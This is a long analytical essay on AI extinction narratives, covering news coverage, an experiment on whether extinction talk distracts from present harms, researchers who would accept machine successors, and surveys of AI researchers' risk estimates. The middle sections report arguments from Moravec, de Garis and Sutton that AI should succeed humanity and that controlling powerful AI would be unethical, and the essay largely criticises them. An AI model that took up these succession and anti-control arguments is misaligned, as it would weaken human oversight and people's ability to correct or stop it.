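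Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare one text from each of three groups. MIRI describes superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and calls for an international halt or strict controls. Andreessen's manifesto describes technology and markets as an engine of endless growth. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be free to refuse harmful systems, even feasible ones. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives present the path of technology as fixed, which leaves lawmakers with fewer choices.

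Their own descriptions do not quite support this. MIRI would not campaign for a halt if it thought the outcome were inevitable, and refusing a system is a choice. The comparison is more convincing on what each group ignores. MIRI's text is mostly about the fate of the species, and in Andreessen's he dismisses people who worry about inequality. One text cannot represent a whole group, though, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge when they call their work a snapshot.

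Many popular images of AI come from fiction. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the dominant stories came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. One praised the vivid stories in books by Tegmark and Bostrom but warned that a risk that is easy to describe is not necessarily the greatest one. People in the industry also draw on fiction. When OpenAI introduced a chatbot with a lifelike voice in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with his computer's voice.

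A warning may also resemble a film because the film-makers consulted the people who gave the warning. Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good advised on the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on the crew. HAL is the model for many later stories. Good had published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965.

Journalists then choose which stories to repeat. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and put 248 (37%) under the theme of "impending danger", though a headline can warn of danger without mentioning extinction. A writer on a University of Nottingham blog searched a newspaper database in June 2023 for articles mentioning AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000. Hinton's resignation and two of the public statements on AI risk fell in those months, so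 journalists had real events to report.

Horváthová studied British articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release to see who appeared in them and whose interests they served. She kept adding articles until they brought no new themes. This is a reasonable way to find out how journalists construct the story, but it cannot show how common the story is. She says her left-wing politics and distrust of corporate power affected the questions she asked.

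Extinction is much less prominent elsewhere than these figures suggest. The Reuters Institute's 2018 factsheet *An Industry-Led Debate* found that most articles in six British outlets were tied to industry concerns, and that journalists often repeated companies' claims about the value of their products. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that three leading American newspapers were cautious and wrote more about current uses of AI than about speculative futures. Their tone was more positive only when developers or vendors were the only ones discussing their own tools. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were also more critical of AI than earlier scholars had assumed.

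Differences in coverage between countries give some evidence that journalism influences the alarm. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compared coverage in six countries and found that outlets prioritized different AI risks in different countries. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also differed. Extinction would affect Israel and India equally, so differences in how often their newspapers mention it must come from something other than the size of the risk. For harms such as surveillance or job losses, the differences might reflect local conditions.

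### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its assumption is that attention is limited, so worry about extinction displaces worry about biased software or fake images. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people.

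| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited the participants through Prolific, an online survey service, and balanced the samples for gender and political views. They assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines with opening sentences about existential risks, one read about immediate harms, one read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

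Reading about existential risks made people more worried about them. It raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study it increased that concern by 0.18 points. In every condition of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

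One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three or four would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

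The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its findings, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions immediately, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, while a parliamentary committee with twenty hearings a year or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that extinction headlines make ordinary readers indifferent to present harms, but they do not test whether legislators and funders neglect those harms.

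Hoes was appropriately cautious about the result in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### What sceptics stand to gain

All four explanations apply equally well to people who dismiss the danger. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum asked whether companies might promote doubt about superintelligence as tobacco and oil companies had promoted doubt about cancer and global warming. He thought most scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate, but he expected large companies to have a strong financial motive to play down the danger if governments considered regulation. He thought such a campaign would probably work because the subject is so uncertain and sceptics are easy to find.

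Roman Yampolskiy made the accusation more directly in the first version of the Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy survey, which he wrote alone. He argued that people whose salaries, shares and research funding depend on unrestricted AI development have an obvious conflict of interest when they judge its safety. He also quoted Baum's suggestion that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth.

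Some critics of the alarm have interests that fit their positions. LeCun attacked rules that might have restricted free models while he worked for Meta, which gave its models away. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Scholars who study AI's present harms gain if funders and journalists lose interest in distant ones, and DAIR, like safety organisations, depends on grants. Alarm and dismissal can both sell books. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*.

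Sceptics also have a community and a ready-made story, about experts who promised too much. AI researchers who remember funding cuts tell newcomers about failed predictions, and the story is as familiar as the one about the rebellious robot. It can lead people to assume that every new forecast will fail too.

Yampolskiy undermines his argument by comparing sceptics with people who deny climate change. Climate scientists' agreement rests on measurements that anyone can check, such as temperatures and the concentration of carbon dioxide. Yampolskiy appeals to a consensus in the AI safety community, which people usually join because they already think the risk is serious. He concedes that doubts about future machines should be called scepticism rather than denial, because nobody can test those machines yet. He also says that most AI developers are the "wrong experts" on safety. That may be true,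 but by the same reasoning safety researchers are the wrong experts on how soon machines will become capable.

Companies can profit both from telling investors that their machines will be immensely powerful and from telling regulators that the machines will be safe. Because a commercial motive can explain both alarm and reassurance, it does little to show which is right, and it would be reasonable to check both claims with equal care.

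### What an origin can show about truth

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideas came from, that doesn't show the ideas are false. R. A. Fisher was a committed eugenicist who also developed much of modern statistics, including the kind of significance test that Hoes and Gilardi used, and his politics are no reason to doubt the test. In the 1950s Fisher disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer while the tobacco industry was paying him as a consultant. People were right to be suspicious, but epidemiologists refuted him by following smokers and non-smokers for years and counting the deaths.

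Social research is more useful for judging how much independent support a claim has. If a hundred signatories all took their argument from Bostrom's book, a reader learns more from reading the book than from counting the signatories. Hinton's testimony is more independent on what neural networks can do, which he has studied for decades, than on whether machines would seek control.

A social explanation can also expose missing steps in an argument. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results. Many tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, usually without explaining how they would. Almost none discussed the chips, money or politics that AI development depends on. Both are weaknesses, whatever the writers' motives. But the first criticism does not apply to Russell's argument, because his coffee robot needs no consciousness.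 The search also covered only two databases of academic journals, and much of the best-known work on both sides has appeared in books, preprints and online posts.

Even a good social explanation seldom reduces the probability of danger to zero, and for catastrophes a small probability may be enough to matter. The philosopher Huw Price makes this point in *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to the *Nature* editorial, arguing that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people need before they take it seriously. Without limits, this principle would oblige people to worry about every imaginable disaster, so there must be some bar, and social research can help show when a claim is supported only by repetition.

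The spread of the idea can affect whether it comes true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses this standard example to argue that people's expectations of advanced AI may cause upheaval before the machines exist, or even if they never do. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and criticises forecasters who describe societies sliding towards disaster without anyone resisting. Superintelligence is more likely to arrive early if companies build faster because they believe it is near and a rival will get there first, and less likely to if the same belief leads governments to restrict the research.

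## Researchers who would accept machine successors, 1988–2026

Most people who predict that machines will replace humanity mean it as a warning. A few AI researchers make the same prediction and say they could accept the result, or that people should be proud of it. They may agree with Yudkowsky or Hinton about what is coming and still see no reason to prevent it.

The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian collected several forecasts about humanity's future. Freeman Dyson called humanity "a magnificent beginning, but not the final word", Rodney Brooks doubted that people would still be the same species in a few generations, and the roboticist Hans Moravec said that "humans clearly face extinction". These short quotations don't show whether the speakers thought the change would be good, though Moravec answered that question elsewhere.

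### Moravec's mind children

Moravec (1988), of Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* that people pass on both genes and culture. Culture is stored in brains, libraries and computers, and it still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without biology. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover". In passages collected on organism.earth, he described a world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and said that this was "not oblivion".

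He explained why in "Superhumanism", a 1995 interview for *Wired*. According to an excerpt kept by Elon University, he said that robots would continue humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. The interviewer, Charles Platt, explained that machine minds would develop from the programs people first wrote, as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they should keep many human priorities.

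The comparison with children is weak in two ways. Humanity continues after parents die, but it would not continue if machines replaced it. And by Moravec's own account machines would keep evolving, so they would tend to lose any human priority that made them less successful at surviving or reproducing.

Early readers of *Mind Children* were divided. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review for *The New York Review of Books*. Platt (1998) wrote that some had found the book "far-fetched or even repugnant", but that its ideas were beginning to seem commonplace. Moravec then said almost nothing in public for nearly two decades, according to the writer Gwern (2026), who reported that a journalist had secured an interview with him in April 2026.

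### De Garis's two answers

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who worked on "artificial brains" in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, was much less comfortable. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he called for a world conference on which species should be dominant. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects", his word for machines of godlike intelligence, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than let them. He expected the war between them to kill billions.

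De Garis's predictions rest on weak estimates. In a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he estimated that a hand-held device storing one bit on each atom could process 10^40 bits a second, against 10^16 for a human brain. The device would be 10^24 times as fast, but greater speed does not by itself mean greater intelligence. He had expected storage on single atoms by about 2020. He predicted the war's death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, but no war since 1945 has come near that curve.

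In *The Artilect War*, an early version of the book, de Garis (2001) wrote "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", but he described his public position as Terran. He accepted that building artilects meant risking that they would exterminate people. He wanted the public to be able to stop the Cosmists in time, and he kept working because he thought the danger was decades away.

He defended his private view with a story. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that it can never evolve into anything more complex, which means there will never be plants, animals or Beethoven. If that would have been a tragedy, he argued, so would a decision never to build artilects. But complex life did not replace bacteria, which still vastly outnumber plants and animals, so the story supports adding new minds to the world better than it supports losing the old ones. Humans also have plans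 and children to lose, which bacteria, as far as anyone knows, did not.

De Garis rejected the hope that people could avoid the choice by merging with machines. He argued that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could in principle have trillions of times the computing power of a brain, so a person with such an implant would be almost entirely machine. He thought Terrans would hate these "cyborgs" as much as they hated artilects.

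### Schmidhuber and Page

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research group developed a neural network that phones later used to recognise speech, has taken a calmer view. In a 2017 talk he asked people to see humanity as one step in the universe's growth towards greater complexity, and not as the last step or the crown of creation. He expects advanced machines to move into space, where most of the energy and raw materials are, and to be interested mainly in one another. A *Guardian* interview that year took its headline from his prediction that they would give people as much attention as people give ants. He offered this as reassurance, although people destroy ants' nests without any ill will when they build roads.

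The best-known remark in favour of succession is second-hand. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at a party in California for caring more about humans than about digital minds. Musk has told the story many times, including to his biographer Walter Isaacson. Max Tegmark, who says he was there, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, while *The New York Times* placed it in 2015. Musk says it helped persuade him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, so he has a reason to tell it in a way that suits him. Tegmark's account makes it likely that Page said something of the kind, but the anecdote doesn't establish what Page believes now.

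### Sutton's case

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta has made the fullest recent argument for accepting machine successors. He helped create reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, and shared the Turing Award for it with Andrew Barto, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Sutton gave a keynote called "AI Succession" in Shanghai on 7 July 2023, according to a copy of his list of talks on the blog fishpoint. That year, according to Turing Post, he said that enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

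In 2025 he set out the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

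Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable, and he gave reasons to welcome it. He argued that understanding the human mind would be an achievement because people have tried to do it for thousands of years. He also thought the universe was passing from an age of replication, in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design. He ranked this transition with the formation of stars, planets and life.

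Present AI does not fit the contrast well. Engineers design the training process for a neural network but understand little about how the trained network reaches its answers, so in that respect it is more like a child than a building. Patel also worried about giving power so fast to "entities we don't fully understand". Sutton asked listeners to take the universe's point of view, but the universe has no preferences about who lives in it, so the ranking is his own.

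### Does it have to happen?

Sutton's four steps assume that nobody can stop something that is possible and that someone wants to do. But scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has verifiably cloned a person since, even without a world government to prevent it. Sutton could reply that cloning people offers little profit or military advantage, whereas AI offers a great deal. Vinge made that argument about automation in 1993.

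The advantage comes from having capable machines, though, and it is less obvious that anyone gains by giving up control of them. A company benefits from software that runs its warehouses, but its owners don't obviously benefit from being unable to replace that software. The strongest reply is that if machines decide faster and better, firms and armies that wait for human approval may lose to those that don't. Whether succession is inevitable therefore depends on how much human oversight would disadvantage those who keep it. Nobody has measured this, since the machines in question do not yet exist.

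Steps 1 and 4 also have problems. Step 1 would stop being true if the first state or company with superintelligent machines used them to dominate the others, which might happen. On step 4, Sutton himself told Patel that most people have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and many of those people are highly intelligent. His argument therefore works only if the gap in intelligence between machines and people matters in a way that the gaps between people do not.

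"Inevitable over time" also leaves the timing open. If the chance of succession is 10% in each century, succession is almost certain eventually, and the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 660 years. If sensible policy cut the chance to 1% a century, reaching 50% would take about 6,900 years. Succession would be just as inevitable, but the policy would have protected some two hundred more generations.

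Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a military technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People therefore choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. Jedlička uses the image to argue against forecasts of slow decline, but it applies equally to Sutton.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar point in a widely read post on 22 November 2026. He thought superintelligence was arriving, but he called it "lazy thinking" to treat it as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote (Giella 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat 2026, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*). Wang doubts that people could control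 a machine a thousand times more intelligent than they are, so he accepts much of Sutton's fourth step, but he rejects the conclusion that people should stand aside.

### What would survive

If succession is avoidable, its supporters need to show that it would be no great loss. They usually argue that species is morally irrelevant, that a mind made of silicon can matter as much as one made of carbon, and that preferring humans is therefore a prejudice like racism.

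The word "speciesism" comes from the animal rights movement. Philosophers such as Peter Singer use it to argue that an animal's suffering counts even though the animal is less intelligent than a person. That principle protects the weaker party, which in this case would be humans, and gives the most intelligent beings no special claim. A person can accept that machines might matter morally and still object to replacing eight billion people, who also matter.

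Machine successors might also have no moral worth, because they might not be conscious. Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technical marvels in which nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, so a handover might replace a world that contains experiences with one that contains none. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, a post in an online discussion group, adds the possibility that the machines exterminate people and die out soon afterwards.

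Sutton told Patel that a digital mind that absorbs knowledge from other minds could take in viruses or hidden goals that "warp you and change you". If so, even a successor that began with good values could lose them. This is another reason for doubt, though Sutton did not present it as one.

Sutton replied that people can choose whether to regard these machines as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship alone is not reassuring, since the Nazis were human too and people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested treating AI as a good parent treats a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm without dictating its career. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach but accepted that people should try to make the future good.

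### Whether people may refuse

Some supporters think resistance would be wrong as well as futile. At a conference in Toronto in June 2023, Sutton said that it was arrogant to presume human goals are best, and that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Rifat reported in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton proposed treating some of them as citizens, though not systems such as self-driving cars.

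That may be a good reason to treat such machines well once they exist, but not to build them, since nobody wrongs a machine by never making it. If controlling them would be slavery and freeing them would be dangerous, the simplest course is not to build them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of what Sutton said in Toronto and added that history holds "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He may be nearly right if he meant deliberate extermination of a whole species. But hunters who only wanted meat wiped out Steller's sea cow within about thirty years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741.

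Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, a point he called very important. That principle is hard to reconcile with his view that succession will come because no one can prevent it. Few of the people succession would affect have had any say. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, raised the same issue about Wang. In posts quoted by Common Dreams, he complained that Wang had neither promised a halt at Meta nor asked governments to impose one. He wanted democratic government, rather than the industry, to set the agenda.

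Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL critique, thinks supporters of succession avoid the word "extinction" by defining it narrowly. *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors. Someone who objects only to the second can claim to oppose extinction while accepting a future with no people. Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost every moral theory condemns a process that involves killing people. Philosophers disagree much more about whether it would be bad if people gradually and freely stopped having children, and supporters of succession have a stronger case there. But neither Moravec nor Sutton has shown that succession would happen that way, and de Garis expected billions of deaths.

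### How common the view is

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will outperform people and how bad the results might be, but not whether respondents would welcome machine successors. There is therefore no reliable figure for how many would. Yampolskiy's sole-authored survey of scepticism lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among more than thirty objections to worrying about AI, which shows that people make this argument but not how many do.

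De Garis used to end his lectures by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk of being wiped out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually got between 40% and 60%. These were informal votes by people who had chosen to attend and had just heard him speak on the subject, and he thought most of them were torn. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically. The story is one guest's paraphrase, and the host expected people to upload their minds, not to be replaced by machines.

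Patel, who has interviewed many AI researchers, introduced Sutton's view as quite different from that of most people he had spoken to, but then agreed with all four steps in Sutton's argument. Resignation to succession may therefore be much more common than enthusiasm for it.

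## What surveys of researchers show, 2012–2026

In 2012 and 2013 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the first well-known survey of opinions on when machines would match people and how badly it might go. They asked four groups for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, and for the chance that its long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than those in later surveys, since a machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

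| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees at conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

People who attended AGI conferences gave the earliest date and the highest chance of catastrophe, three times the chance given by the most cited researchers. They also supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so their answers strongly influenced the pooled date of 2040 and the pooled 18% chance of catastrophe.

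### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who had argued that people alarmed about AI confused intelligence with autonomy, thought Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI, the field's professional association, sent one anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record in the field. The question included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and fellows chose when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

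Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked about threats at all. They pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and that Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were too early. Etzioni's article treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and so counted both men as unworried. By that reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

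Dafoe and Russell were right that researchers who predict a late date may still be worried, but their evidence of worry was thin. They wrote that more than half of Bostrom's top researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity. Only 29 people in that group had replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15. The figure also combined "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe. The alternative headline would also have been unfair, because Etzioni's question had no "I don't know" option. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that both sides wanted to judge the risk from data.

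### Four waves of one survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, using two conferences for the first two waves and five conferences and a journal afterwards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves and compares them with 2016. The fourth wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio covered them in detail.

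| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

For 2016, the last column refers to "extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI, with human extinction as the example. For later waves, it refers to a direct question about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That question combines two of the claims in "machines will surpass and replace us", extinction and permanent loss of control. Because people could lose control and survive, a respondent who answers 10% may put the chance of extinction itself much lower.

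Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%, so the dates are not the median respondent's guesses. This method gives a lot of influence to sceptics who expect a long wait. If four respondents in ten see no real chance of HLMI this century, the average cannot reach 50% this century until the other six put the chance at about 83%.

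The answers also depend on how the team asks for years and probabilities. Half of the respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half are given years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The team combines both groups in its headline date.

### Two dates 56 years apart

The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give even odds for every occupation until 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The gap has been more than 50 years in every wave of the survey, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

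The questions differ in ways that might matter. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last that machines can take over. They have therefore just thought about the hardest case when they reach the general question, whereas nothing prompts them to do so before the question about tasks. If a minority think that some job will resist automation for centuries, their answers would also make the average date considerably later.

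Whatever the cause, the two questions produced forecasts 56 years apart, 2042 and 2098. That gap is about three times as large as the change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2024 waves. Both dates come from the same survey, so anyone who quotes one of them as the field's forecast is choosing between two answers.

The near-term forecasts are steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for all occupations moved 48 years closer. The survey also asks about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payments website, and the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both waves moved only one year closer on average. Part of the difference arises because a task expected within ten years cannot move 13 years closer. But the general forecast also moved much further than most of the specific ones as a share of the remaining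 time, which suggests that some of the change came from a new mood about AI rather than from new evidence about what it can do.

### From 5% to 10%

The median chance that respondents gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion changed only slightly. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when more than half of respondents say 10% or more. That share was about 47% in 2023, across the three versions of the question, and 51% in 2024. The average answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

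The same jump appears within the 2023 survey. On one version of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and the median was 10%. On the general version, 47% did, and the median was 5%.

The answers to those two versions also show a mistake in reasoning. The general version asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by any AI advance, while the other asks only about cases in which people cause that outcome by failing to control advanced AI. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable, yet the respondents who were asked about it gave higher answers. Psychologists know the pattern well. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, students gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than other students gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Naming a cause makes an event easier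 to imagine, and people mistake that ease for likelihood.

Respondents may still have had real views, since every version of the question gave a median of 5% or 10%. But the difference between 5% and 10% is too small to support much of an argument.

### What the respondents think would happen after HLMI

The survey also covers the steps between human-level machines and catastrophe. One question presents the argument for an intelligence explosion, that if AI systems did nearly all research, progress might become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% for two years after HLMI and 60% for thirty years after.

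These answers have barely changed since 2016, when the last figure was 50% and the others were the same. Over those seven years, the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, so researchers seem to have changed their minds about when human-level machines will arrive but not about what would follow.

On escape from control, the 2023 respondents judged how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent thought only one trait less likely than not, that a system would "take actions to attain power". Yet 54% called the problem Russell describes, of machines that do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, very important or among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems, but not more valuable to work on now.

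Researchers are often both hopeful and worried about AI. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Concern about safety also doesn't translate directly into a preference for slower progress. In the 2024 wave, 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, but respondents divided almost evenly on what pace of progress would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower.

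### Who replied

The most serious objection to these figures is that most of the people invited never answered. In December 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. It dropped 472 replies because the invitations had gone to the wrong people, and 1,489 of the remaining respondents answered one of the extinction questions. About 760 of them (51%) gave a chance of 10% or more.

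If everyone who did not answer would have said less than 10%, the true share who would say 10% or more is 760 out of 19,874, or about 4%. If all of them would have said 10% or more, it is about 96%. The replies alone are compatible with any share in between. Removing people who were invited by mistake, assuming they were as common among those who did not answer as among those who did, narrows the range only to 5–95%.

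Neither extreme is plausible. The true share depends on how much more willing one group was to reply than the other. For a range of such differences, the table shows the true share that would produce 51% among the replies.

| How likely people who would answer 10% or more were to reply, compared with everyone else | True share who would answer 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
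| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Five times as likely | 17% |

To bring the true share below 10%, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply as the others.

Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from 2023. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so most people could not have based their decision to reply on their views about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have dropped out halfway in annoyance. She thinks members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about those effects little or hardly at all gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

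The last check is the best one because it shows that enthusiasts did not produce the result. However, it only compares some respondents with others, so it misses researchers who delete any email about the future of AI. Grace mentions a very small informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure. If it were right for 2024, and all of those people would have answered less than 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 46%, and the median would probably return to 5%. That would erase the reported rise but not the broad finding.

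Women responded at about two-thirds the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the overall results slightly less alarming. The regional difference in timelines already existed in 2016, when respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74. The two groups read the same papers, so something other than technical knowledge must explain much of the gap.

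Some medical journals expect at least 60% of the people invited to a survey to respond, and no survey of AI researchers on this scale has come near that. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts' rate is therefore normal, but the views of the 90% who didn't respond are still unknown.

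Self-selection can strongly affect survey results when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject, using nearly the same extinction question that AI Impacts asked in 2023. Before the talk, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI Impacts' respondents. The surveys were more than two years apart and the questions differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

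Critics have also questioned the organisers. *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the 2023 survey to effective altruism and reported the complaint that the movement's interest in speculative futures distracts from present harms. Grace replied that money for such work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please funders, and that much of it was used to pay respondents about $50 each to reduce bias. Effective altruism's influence is a reason to examine the questions closely, which anyone can do because AI Impacts publishes them.

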